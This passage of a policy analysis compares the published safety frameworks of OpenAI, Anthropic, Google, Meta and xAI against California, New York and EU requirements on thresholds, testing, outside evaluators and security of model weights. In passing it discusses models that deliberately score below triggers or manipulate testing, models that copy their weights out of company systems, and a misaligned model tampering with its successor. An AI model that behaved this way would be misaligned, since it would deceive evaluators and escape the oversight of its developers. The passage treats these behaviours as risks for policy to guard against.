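| Google, April 2026 | "Critical" levels for severe harm and "tracked" levels for lesser harm | Qualitative throughout | One exploratory level |
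| Meta, April 2026 | "Moderate or lower", "high" and "critical" | Benchmark results for some cyber risks, and some quantitative elements for loss of control | No threshold |
| xAI, August 2025 | Limits on risk that remains after safeguards | Figures for biological and chemical risks and for loss of control | No threshold |

Anthropic's compliance framework resembles OpenAI's, which came out five months later. Both companies judge remaining risk by "the scale and probability of harm" and by reviewing the tiers for each risk. Anthropic's upper cyber tier shows how quickly a company can run out of tiers. It concerns fully autonomous cyber operations, and the Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in nearly every major operating system and browser, and wrote working exploits without human guidance. If Anthropic concluded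 that Mythos had reached the upper tier, the Code would require it to write a third tier.

Both companies also have more quantitative thresholds in their voluntary documents. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a working definition of automated research that combines qualitative and quantitative requirements. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses a more quantitative baseline for its highest threshold on AI research and development. OpenAI's compliance document has no equivalent, although self-improvement is the only part of its loss-of-control tiers not labeled exploratory. This may be because the companies have an incentive to keep precise promises out of legally binding documents, or because they consider these thresholds too experimental for a legal text.

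Google also sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels, to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next assessment. These partly serve the same purpose as the Code's forecasts, though they give no dates. At least one of Google's thresholds used to be more exact. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of changes between versions of frameworks, reports that it concerned AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". When Google announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels, it changed this to acceleration "from historical rates", which removed both the multiplier and the comparison period.

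Meta's cyber thresholds are the closest of the four to METR's example. For two of its three cyber outcomes, Meta first runs a simple set of challenges. A model that scores below the threshold can't be rated above "moderate or lower", and one that does better goes on to a more complex set. Meta discloses no comparable performance thresholds for chemical and biological risks, where it commits only to combining automated tests, expert attack simulations and human studies.

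xAI's figures are a reminder that a number can be checkable and still miss the point. Its biological and chemical threshold applied to results on a set of harmless and restricted questions, with safeguards in place. A good score might show that a filter worked, but the model behind the filter could still have the dangerous knowledge. The Code avoids this problem by requiring tiers defined by capabilities. xAI has replaced this version twice, in December 2025 and June 2026, according to Zhu, so its current thresholds may differ.

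### Which wording changed the text

California's threshold requirement probably changed little, since companies already had thresholds. Its definition of catastrophic risk had a clearer effect. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's compliance document instead uses more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, as does Anthropic's. Both companies took these figures almost directly from the law, although OpenAI's wording leaves out the serious injuries that California also counts. The figures define the harm but not the capability that could cause it, and OpenAI does not explain how any of its tiers relates to them.

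The Code's list of risks also seems to have changed what companies wrote. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* lists the thresholds in the company's voluntary policy, which cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research. The company's compliance framework also covers cyber offense, nuclear and radiological threats, and manipulation. California's law could account for all the additions except manipulation, which only the Code requires. Anthropic did not mention manipulation when it announced the framework in December 2025, but the March version had two tiers for it. Anthropic has since withdrawn the earlier texts from its portal, as Zhu notes, so outsiders can't check whether the first version already included those tiers.

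OpenAI's empty heading fits the same explanation, because without the Code, OpenAI would have had little reason to include a section on a risk it had no tiers for. Meta, which declined to sign the Code in 2025, has no threshold for manipulation. Google's exploratory level is weaker evidence, because Google does not present its framework as a response to any particular law.

The word "measurable" had much less visible effect. OpenAI repeated it but gave no measurements, and the thresholds that Anthropic and Google published are mainly or entirely qualitative. Meta has no duty under the Code to make its tiers measurable, yet it published the most usable cyber test of the group. The signatories' unpublished frameworks might contain better tiers. But in what they published, companies adopted the Code's headings and California's figures more readily than they met the general requirement that tiers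 be measurable.

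## Assessment methods and mitigations

A company with a well-defined threshold can still fail to notice when a model crosses it, or notice and do little. Three items on California's list (available from Public.law) address this: assessing thresholds, "applying mitigations", and reviewing the assessments and mitigations before deploying a model or using it "extensively internally". The Code goes further on both testing and safeguards.

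### When companies test

California's act requires the review to be part of the decision to release a model, so it must happen before release. The act doesn't specify when testing must begin or how often the company must repeat it. The requirement also covers extensive internal use, which matters because a developer may use a model for months before selling it, for example to write code or help train its successor. But the act doesn't define "extensively", so each company decides when its own use requires a review.

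The European Commission's Code provides for two kinds of testing. A signatory carries out a full assessment before it puts a model on the market, and again if something materially undermines its reasons for accepting the model's risks. It also runs lighter evaluations, which may be automated, at "trigger points" throughout the model's life. The signatory may define these points by elapsed time, training compute, stage of development or user access, among other things, but must describe and justify them in its framework. Early tests are useful because a company that tests only the finished model may find that it has stored the model for weeks on servers without enough protection against theft.

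METR's example framework shows how exact such an entry can be. Its fictional developer tests at every doubling of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), after each phase of post-training, before giving new teams access, and before giving the model new tools. If a training run ended with ten times the effective compute it had at its first test, it would have passed three doublings, and an official with the logs could look for three more tests. METR leaves the justification for the developer to fill in. It also ends its list of trigger points with "and/or", so a company that copied the passage word for word could argue that it had not promised to test at all of them.

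OpenAI writes that its risk assessment "may take place throughout" a model's lifecycle, which mentions the topic but makes no commitment that a test log could show was broken. OpenAI may run lighter tests "from time to time", at trigger points that "may include" the release of an updated model or a suspected change in its risks. The public text gives no reason for choosing these points, although the Code requires one in the full framework. OpenAI is firmer about releases, stating that every covered model goes through a set of evaluations before deployment. An outsider with the records could check that some evaluations took place, but not that they were the ones OpenAI had promised.

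Google is more definite. It assesses a new frontier model against its critical levels before the first external release, except for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. This commitment is close to checkable. For later versions, Google repeats the assessment only if the model has meaningful new capabilities that Google believes could undermine its case for accepting the risk. An outsider could check the test scores but would have trouble disproving Google's belief.

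According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro reached Google's alert threshold for cyberattacks, and Google responded by testing more often and speeding up its safeguards. Under the current framework, Google may also respond by changing the alert threshold if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risks remain acceptable. This is reasonable if the first threshold was too low, but it means reaching the threshold does not commit Google to adding any safeguard.

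### How rigorous the tests must be

California's list sets no quality standard, so a short multiple-choice quiz could arguably count as assessing a threshold. The Code sets standards for full assessments in an appendix. The tests must have internal validity, meaning the results are accurate in the test setting. A signatory can show this with large samples, repeated runs and checks that the test questions did not leak into the training data. The tests must also have external validity, meaning the results are a fair guide to behavior outside the laboratory. Other researchers must be able to reproduce the results.

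Testers must also get as much out of a model as the attackers the company worries about could, such as criminals who retrain it and connect it to hacking tools. They must minimize the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. They should have enough time, and the Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most risks and methods.

These rules govern a signatory's conduct more than the text of its framework. The framework needs only a high-level description of the testing process, so a signatory could run excellent tests and still publish a short, vague framework. The AI Office would learn how good the tests were from the model report, which must explain how the signatory ran and scored each relevant evaluation and include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs.

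The companies describe their methods mostly in general terms. OpenAI calls its evaluations "state-of-the-art" and "science-backed", but readers can't check these claims without knowing what the evaluations are. It is more specific about how it interprets the results, treating a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do because better tools and prompts may later bring out more. Google tries to give models suitable tools and computing power during tests, but it doesn't name the tests. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a staff member of the research organization GovAI, found it unclear which evaluations would show that a model had reached Google's threshold for stealth and situational awareness. The reviewer considered this arguably the most important of Google's new lower-level thresholds to get right.

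### When a company accepts the remaining risk

After testing a model and adding safeguards, a company has to decide whether the remaining risk is low enough to proceed. The Code requires a signatory to describe its criteria for this decision and explain why they keep risks acceptable. If a risk is not acceptable, the signatory must not proceed until it is, which may mean withholding, restricting or recalling the model. However, the signatory chooses the criteria, and the Code sets no maximum probability of disaster.

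The criteria must include a safety margin in case the model improves after the test, the testers underestimated it, or attackers defeat the safeguards. A company could express the margin as a number. For example, if its tier began at a 50 percent success rate on a set of hacking tasks, it might act at 35 percent because its earlier tests had underestimated models by up to 15 points. The Code only requires the margin to be "appropriate", so a company can also apply one by judgment. Anthropic did this when it launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, activating its stronger "ASL-3" safeguards before it had determined whether the model needed them.

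OpenAI relies on "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has reached a threshold, and it has as much discretion in judging the remaining risk. It promises not to exceed "acceptable risk levels" but does not define an acceptable level, so the rule amounts to not releasing models that OpenAI thinks it should not release. OpenAI does promise to document why it accepted a model's risks and what could invalidate that reasoning, which would give an investigator something to test the decision against.

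Google's one clear rule is that it accepts the risk if a model has reached none of its thresholds. Its rule for a model that has reached a misuse threshold is circular, because the risk is acceptable if Google judges that safeguards have reduced it to an acceptable level. In making that judgment, Google may consider what other companies have released. If a rival's public model is similarly capable and has few safeguards, Google may treat the added risk of its own release as low. This is partly reasonable, since an attacker could use the rival's model instead. But if every company reasoned this way, one careless release would lower the standard for all of them.

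### Safeguards for each tier

California's item on mitigations lets a company wait for test results before choosing its safeguards. The Code, by contrast, requires the framework to describe which safety and security mitigations the signatory would need "once each systemic risk tier is reached". A signatory therefore has to commit to mitigations before it knows which product they will delay. The description need only be "high-level", but the safeguards themselves must be robust against attempts to get around them.

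OpenAI's published framework tailors safeguards to a model's capabilities "as appropriate" but lists none for tier 2 or tier 3. The monitoring tools it mentions are ways to find out whether a model needs more safeguards. OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework was more specific in 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) describes it as setting capability levels at which additional safeguards or a bar on deployment apply. Meta's 2025 framework, which the company has since replaced, was less specific about its choice of safeguards. Its full mitigation strategy would be "informed by the risk assessment", which largely restates California's item.

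Google links its thresholds to security but not to other safeguards. It recommends a level of protection against theft for each threshold, using a scale based on one from the research organization RAND. It recommends level "2+" for a model that greatly helps with cyberattacks, and level 4 for one that could fully automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams. Google weakens this link by allowing itself to proceed also if "we otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate", for instance because rivals protect similar models no better. For safeguards against misuse by customers, Google describes a process of development, testing and review, but the specific measures "may be determined when" a model reaches the threshold.

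Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes the most specific link between capabilities and safeguards, in a table that lists capability thresholds beside the safeguards Anthropic plans for each. For models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic will keep filters "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", an earlier system for blocking dangerous exchanges. It will also keep access controls for trusted users who are exempt from the filters. An outsider could test the old and new filters with the same attacks and compare the results, although Anthropic doesn't specify the attacks.

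For automated research, Anthropic plans to make its own staff better at finding ways around its safeguards than all its bug bounty participants combined, a goal that is also measurable. But the plans in this column come partly from a "roadmap" of goals that Anthropic says are not hard commitments.

### A vague sentence and a checkable one

The following sentences are about the least that an invented company could write on mitigations under each instrument.

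| Instrument | Thinnest wording that arguably complies |
|---|---|
| California and Illinois | "When an assessment shows a potential for catastrophic risk, our safety team applies safeguards in proportion to it." |
| New York | "When an assessment shows a potential for catastrophic risk, our safety team proposes safeguards, which may include refusal training, filters and account bans. Five senior managers review the proposal within ten days and approve it, amend it or ask for more tests." |
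| The Code | "Tier 1 models need our standard safety and security measures, tier 2 models need enhanced measures, and tier 3 models need our strongest measures." |

New York's "in detail" requirement makes the company add a committee and a deadline. An outsider could check whether the managers met within ten days, but the managers could approve any safeguards, or none. The Code's version is the only one that distinguishes between tiers, but it contains no identifiable safeguard. It is also the most open to challenge, because a signatory must keep its framework state of the art.

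A company that wanted outsiders to be able to check its commitment might write this instead:

> "If a model reaches biological tier 2, we give nobody outside the company access to it until a filter screens every answer and 20 hired testers, with 40 hours each, have all failed to get a usable answer to any of ten restricted questions."

Each clause removes a choice that the California sentence leaves to the company:

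- **"If a model reaches biological tier 2"** replaces "a potential for catastrophic risk". The duty starts at a defined point, provided that the company has made the tier measurable.
- **"we give nobody outside the company access to it until"** replaces "applies". The safeguards must come first, and an outsider could compare the date of the tests with the date when the first customer logged in.
- **"a filter screens every answer"** replaces "safeguards". The company would break its promise if it filtered only free accounts and exempted large customers.
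- **"20 hired testers, with 40 hours each, have all failed"** replaces "in proportion to it". The company has to show that the filter works, and one success by one tester blocks the release.

The sentence still has gaps. The company could hire mediocre testers or interpret "usable" narrowly. It has promised nothing about internal use, which California's list also covers, or about what happens if somebody bypasses the filter after release. Even if all 20 testers fail, the company can't confidently rule out that about one in seven similar attackers would succeed, because 20 testers who each independently had a 14 percent chance of success would all fail about 5 percent of the time. The company would have kept its promise, but regulators might reasonably want a more demanding one.

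### The case for leaving details out

Developers have a serious argument against writing sentences like this into legal documents, because the details go out of date. Hacking tasks that separate safe models from dangerous ones this year may be useless next year if every new model can solve them, and a filter that stops current attacks may fail against new ones. Anthropic argued for transparency rules that do not lock in technical approaches that "may not make sense over time". It writes in its scaling policy that it cannot currently give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which mitigations will make it safe. Google also writes that it can't always anticipate the right safeguards for models beyond the current frontier.

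Publishing pass marks can also encourage gaming. If a framework makes 50 percent the trigger for expensive safeguards, a team under pressure to release has a reason to stop improving its prompts when the model scores 48. The team could also train the model to fail the listed tasks without removing the underlying ability. If the framework was in its training data, the model itself might deliberately score below the trigger to avoid restrictions. Anthropic warns that AI may become better able to "detect and manipulate testing".

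Anthropic also defends flexibility on competitive grounds. Its earlier policy committed it to reduce its own models' risks to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. It dropped that approach in February 2026, arguing that if careful companies paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* argued that, on balance, honesty about such constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that "nothing in RSP v3 is a commitment". That seems too strong for the promise about filters, but it is a fair complaint about the safeguards that Anthropic recommends for the whole industry without promising to adopt them alone.

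The published frameworks are vaguer than these arguments justify. Both California's law and the Code allow a company to date a test and replace it when it becomes outdated, so staleness is a weak reason to omit the test a company uses now. A company can also commit to a minimum result without specifying the technique, as Anthropic does in its promise about filters, so that engineers can replace the filter without weakening the commitment.

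A company can reduce gaming by publishing its threshold and keeping the test tasks secret. A threshold such as "half of a set of tasks that take experts eight hours" shows readers when the company must act without revealing to a model or an attacker which tasks are in the set. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic did something similar in 2025 when it kept its list of specific chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities of concern out of its public policy but shared it with selected organizations, such as the AI Safety Institute. Both legal regimes leave room for this, since California allows redactions and the AI Office sees the full text.

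## Third-party review and security practices

A company that keeps its test tasks out of its public framework can still show them to an outside reviewer. The fifth item on California's list covers a developer's approach to using third parties for this kind of review, and the seventh covers how it protects unreleased model weights. The law requires only a description of each. A company writing about security can cite standards the computer industry has developed over decades, but standards for outside review of AI models are only starting to appear.

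### The rules on outside evaluators

California's SB 53 lets a company use no outside assessors if it says so. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that without outside verification the state would probably act only on egregious violations. It also said a company could lawfully write that it does "essentially nothing" about a risk it considers unimportant. This second claim may be overstated for thresholds, since the act seems to require at least one, but it is fair for outside review.

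The Code starts from the opposite default. Under Appendix 3.5, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. There are two exceptions:

- **The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.** The reference model must have been on the market before the Code or have passed a full assessment. The new model must score no higher on tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from minor differences that do not materially increase the risk. The company must also know of nothing else that would make it materially riskier.
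- **The company looked early and could not appoint anyone qualified.** The Code's example of a proper search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

A company can hardly apply the exception for similarly safe models to a flagship that it advertises as its most capable yet. The exception for companies that fail to find an evaluator is easier to abuse, because a company could offer terms that no good evaluator would accept. But it would have to justify the missing evaluation in its model report, and by late 2026 it would have trouble arguing that no evaluators exist.

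Under the Code, evaluators are independent if they have no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory and reach their conclusions free from its control. They must get adequate access, information and time. After release, the signatory must give outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and the version with the fewest safeguards. The signatory normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

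These rules govern conduct, and the Code's list of framework contents has no separate item for outside evaluators. A signatory could therefore comply with every rule and give the subject one line in its framework. One line can be specific enough for an official to check whether the developer has done what it says. In METR's example framework, the developer writes that "we provide" independent evaluators with access to its most capable model versions, including their reasoning traces and versions with minimal safeguards, for each systemic risk it has identified.

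### OpenAI's framework and its embedded assessors

OpenAI writes in its Frontier Governance Framework that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts" when it assesses risks or judges whether safeguards are sufficient. This input "may include" independent evaluators. OpenAI could consult nobody without breaking this commitment, because the wording only permits what OpenAI could already do.

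The sentence probably satisfies California's requirement, since a company that says it consults outsiders when it chooses to has described its approach. It is harder to reconcile with the Code, which requires outside evaluation unless an exception applies. The fuller version that OpenAI gave the AI Office may be firmer, but the public summary makes this evaluation look optional.

OpenAI has done more than its framework requires. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) calls independent assessments "critical" to the safety of frontier AI. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol with access to the model's raw chain of thought, the unedited text in which it reasons before answering. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. The approval requirement doesn't mean OpenAI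 controlled METR's conclusions, but readers can't tell what the company would have refused to approve.

On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to host outside evaluators with "employee level" access, matching a pledge by Anthropic. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI then issued principles for outside assessors, which include giving the company time to fix problems before publication. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors.

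*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, gives the terms of its review in unusual detail. Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, reviewing the tests the company uses to detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks. They may examine a handful of models, including at least one used only inside OpenAI. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. It can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive an unredacted report. Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests OpenAI refused.

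The ban on publishing results about internal-only models has the biggest downside of these terms. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that some of the worst risks may arise inside a company long before release, for instance if a misaligned model tampers with its successor. California's framework list covers internal use for the same reason. Under the agreement, if Transluce found such a problem in an internal-only model, the board committee would learn of it but the public would not.

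Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six staff working inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert their developers' controls during training, testing or internal use. OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the limits of its work.

Transluce writes that its own access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. Many safety researchers made the same complaint about the whole program, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that the program fell short of Altman's pledge but welcomed it as a voluntary step. Both judgments seem right, but because the program is voluntary, it offers little legal protection. California's adherence duty covers what a company writes in its framework, and OpenAI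 could end the pilots next month without breaking any promise in the framework it published in May.

OpenAI could change this by writing the arrangement into its framework. California gives companies 30 days to publish a material change, so if OpenAI amended the text on the day it announced the pilots, the public might not see the new wording until December 16. New York's law may also lead OpenAI to make this change from January 1, because it requires a detailed description of how a company "handles" its use of third parties. A sentence about what OpenAI may do would meet that requirement poorly, especially when the company has four signed agreements to describe.

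Keeping pilots out of a legal document is defensible, because OpenAI does not yet know which arrangements work and can't promise that a particular nonprofit will have staff for every model. But it could follow the Code and promise to seek an independent evaluator for each model that may reach a new tier, and to publish an explanation if it fails to appoint one. That promise would be checkable and would not tie OpenAI to any organization or method.

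### METR's access at Anthropic

Anthropic's arrangement gives outsiders deeper access. In *An update on independent evaluators*, dated October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto the team's reports but can require some redactions.

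The first results came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's reasoning on the central points, although METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

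METR's access still revealed a disagreement that outsiders would otherwise have missed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the company's August report. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR went no further than "plausible" despite having extensive non-public data. Access is of limited help to an evaluator when the evidence is open to several interpretations or the threshold is hard to apply.

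Vague frameworks weaken outside review partly because they give evaluators no specific commitments to check. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that embedded evaluators should "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments". Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly proposed building assessments around confirming or refuting a developer's safety claims. An evaluator cannot determine whether a company has kept a promise of "appropriate" safeguards, no matter how many internal documents the company shares.

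SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objected that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that METR's staff are too close to the company. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The first objection is hard to answer while the arrangement depends on Anthropic's goodwill. Whether the second holds depends on the standard of independence. Friendships might disqualify a financial auditor, but the Code's definition focuses on financial, operational and management ties, and leaves personal ties to "suitable conflict of interest policies".

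Companies could make future promises about outside review more specific by citing shared terms. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Transluce will document its working conditions at OpenAI using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. A company could promise an evaluation under AEF-1 for every new tier in one sentence, and readers would know which published conditions to look for.

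### The duty to protect model weights

California's item on security is narrower than most of the list. According to Public.law, it covers practices to secure unreleased model weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or ...". It does not specify how strong an attacker the company should be able to stop, so the wording fits practices that would stop only an amateur as well as those that would stop a foreign intelligence service.

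"Unreleased model weights" is also slightly ambiguous. The better reading is that it covers any weights a company has not published, including those behind a chatbot with millions of users, because a thief could do as much damage with them as with the weights of a model that hasn't launched. But a company might argue that the phrase covers only models it has not yet launched.

The Code avoids this ambiguity by requiring a company to protect a model's weights until it publishes them for download or securely deletes them. It exempts models less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. Each signatory must define a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop, including at least insiders and the kind of well-funded criminal team described in the Code's glossary. An insider can be an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the company's systems.

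The Code lists security measures in far more detail than any other subject in a framework. A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but must justify the choice to the AI Office. OpenAI's security table follows this list closely. Its four headings are almost identical to four of the Code's, but its entries are less precise.

| Subject | Measure listed in the Code | OpenAI's public text |
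|---|---|---|
| Encryption of weights | At least 256-bit security, with keys on a dedicated chip | Encryption in storage and in transit |
| Copies of weights | A secure register of every device and location that holds them | No equivalent |
| Access through software | Checks on who has access at least every six months | "Regular review" |
| Staff | Background checks, and training on insider threats | Screening and regular training |
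| Models that might copy themselves out | Isolated environments, such as virtual machines | Isolated environments, with outgoing connections restricted by default |

OpenAI also mentions multi-party approval, which is not on the Code's list and would stop one rogue employee from acting alone. But the public text does not define a Security Goal. OpenAI writes that its measures meet "the goals described above", which are to prevent unauthorized access, disclosure and compromise, without specifying any attackers.

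### What a named standard adds

OpenAI is most specific about security when it refers to outside standards, writing that it holds ISO 27001 certification and undergoes SOC 2 Type II audits. ISO 27001 is an international standard for running a security program, under which a company identifies its risks, chooses controls and has an outside body certify the result. In a SOC 2 Type II audit, an accounting firm tests whether the controls a company describes worked over a period of months. The requirements are published, and auditors could confirm or deny OpenAI's claims. The claim of ISO 27001 certification, for example, would become false if the certificate lapsed.

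The certificates are limited evidence that model weights are secure. A company chooses which systems its ISO certificate covers, so it could certify the systems that run its business products and leave out the research cluster where it trains its next model. OpenAI says its security program protects weights, but does not say whether the certificates cover every place that holds them. It also describes its program as "aligned with" three related standards, one on cloud services and two on personal data, which is a weaker claim than certification.

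Neither kind of audit measures security against a particular attacker. An auditor may confirm that a company reviews its access lists every quarter, as it promised, without checking whether a state-backed team could still steal the model's weights.

RAND's scale, which the Code cites as relevant guidance, addresses this problem. Its five security levels correspond to increasingly capable attackers, from amateurs at level 1 to the top-priority operations of the most capable states at level 5. METR uses the scale in its example framework, which requires the fictional developer to meet level 3 before it builds a model that reaches METR's cyber tier. METR describes level 3 security as preventing theft "by most malicious attackers". The passage gives a deadline, a trigger and a class of attacker, and an engineer can look up what level 3 involves.

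Google also uses security levels based on RAND's, so readers can tell what kind of attacker the protections at each threshold are meant to stop, although Google reserves the right to proceed with less protection. OpenAI lists controls but doesn't say which attackers they should stop. Readers could check more of the individual practices in OpenAI's framework, but they can learn more from Google's about whether the protection would be strong enough for a dangerous model.

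Unlike the issuers of the certificates, RAND does not certify anyone, so a company that claims level 3 on the RAND scale may be relying on its own opinion. The two kinds of standard work better together. A company could promise to meet level 3 before it trains a model that reaches a given tier, and have an outside security firm confirm in writing that every system holding the weights meets that level.

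### Publishing security details without helping thieves

Companies have a stronger reason to withhold details about security than about almost any other subject in a framework. For example, if a company disclosed that its monitoring raises an alarm when more than 50 gigabytes leave a server in a day, a thief could avoid the alarm by copying the weights at 40 gigabytes a day. The names of its monitoring tools, the locations of its backups and the number of people who can approve a transfer would also help an attacker plan.

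Other details carry little risk. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning that a company uses 256-bit encryption, because nobody can guess a key of that length. A company can also publish the class of attacker it prepares for, the date of its last outside review and the capability level at which it will strengthen its security. If it publishes a commitment to level 4, criminals might try elsewhere, and a powerful government might learn that level 4 is not enough to keep it out, but that government could probably find this out by other means. Security concerns therefore justify withholding the alarm settings, but they don't justify a statement as vague as "we maintain strong security".

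Disclosing information only to a regulator resolves much of the remaining conflict. Under the Code, a signatory's model report must describe its Security Goal and every security measure it has applied, and explain how the measures meet the goal. The report also includes any available outside security reviews, as far as confidentiality obligations allow. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except those that national security laws require, and EU law obliges the Office to protect confidential information. The company can then remove sensitive passages from the public summary.

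This has drawbacks. The AI Office's files would be valuable to a spy because they describe the defenses of several leading developers in one place. Outsiders also have to trust officials to notice weak security, much as readers of METR's redacted assessment have to trust METR. But officials who know security details, such as alarm settings, can at least ask whether they are sensible.

California has no comparable private channel for frameworks, so the state might not see the full text of a redacted security section until something had gone wrong. Embedded evaluators could partly fill this gap, because they can read the security documents and publish a judgment without revealing the details. Anthropic says it hosts them because some of its safety information could help "malicious actors" or is commercially sensitive. However, the evaluators work under a contract with the company and cannot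 make it fix what they find.

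## Whether frameworks became more specific once the law applied

Frameworks now cover more subjects, but there is little sign that they have become more specific. Nobody appears to have scored them against California's list or the Code's, or to have graded the same companies with the same criteria before and after California's act took effect in January 2026. The best available evidence is a detailed grading of older frameworks, a broader report card from the following summer, and a study that tracked individual promises from one version of a framework to the next.

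### What each grading measures

A framework can improve in coverage, specificity or strictness without improving in the other two. A company that adds a paragraph on manipulation improves its framework's coverage even if it commits to nothing there, and a specific commitment can still be lax.

METR's survey of common elements identifies what the policies share, such as plans for oversight and for updating the policy, but does not score them. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung's *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) proposes seven criteria with grades from A to F, but does not apply them to any company.

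The most detailed measure of specificity is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the research group SaferAI. It scored twelve companies from 0 to 100 percent on each of 65 weighted criteria. A framework got 0 if it never mentioned the criterion's subject, 25 for a partial treatment with few details, and 75 for substantial detail with minor gaps. Commitments worded as "we may consider" scored lower than those worded as "we will". Two researchers did the first scoring, and two others reviewed every score for consistency.

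Anthropic came first with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24 percent, but SaferAI had helped write G42's framework. The Canadian company Cohere came last with 8 percent, and the median was 18. The scores do not measure strictness, because a company could set its thresholds far too high and still score well.

The gaps between companies suggest where a content requirement might help most. A framework that copied the best governance provisions in the industry would have scored 75 percent on governance, compared with a median of 20 percent. Companies could therefore improve a lot by adopting practices that a rival had already written down, such as naming an executive responsible for risk. A framework that copied the best provisions on analyzing and evaluating risk, which includes setting thresholds, would have scored only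 39 percent in that category. A law can't easily improve thresholds by getting companies to copy each other if none of them has written good ones.

All twelve frameworks date from before California's act took effect, so these scores are a baseline. If SaferAI keeps its method fixed, as it intends to, a second round of scoring could test directly whether frameworks have become more specific.

The summer 2026 index from the Future of Life Institute includes evidence up to June 3, six days after OpenAI published its compliance document. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, four of which concern safety frameworks. The experts chose their own weights, so their grades mix coverage, specificity and strictness.

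| Company | *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025 | Future of Life Institute, grade for frameworks, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 16% | D |

The two rankings are almost the same, but one uses percentages and the other uses letter grades, so comparing them can't establish whether any company's text improved. Some of the grades also don't describe a text. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D- without having published a framework, and the Institute attributes their grades largely to Chinese regulation. The French company Mistral, which has no published framework either, got an F. The Code does not always require companies to publish one, so Mistral may have given the AI Office a framework that the graders never saw.

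The Institute's written findings are more useful here. It found that companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these still had "weak teeth". Some lacked quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits or clear decision authority. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally, making their commitments less strict. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), this suggests that the voluntary system began eroding before governments had a durable alternative.

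### Following promises from one version to the next

Zhu's study comes closest to a before-and-after test. It covers twelve revisions by seven companies and records whether each commitment in the old version stayed the same, became stronger or weaker, disappeared, or moved to another document. A commitment counted as weaker if, for example, its scope narrowed or "will" became "may", even if it became stronger in another respect.

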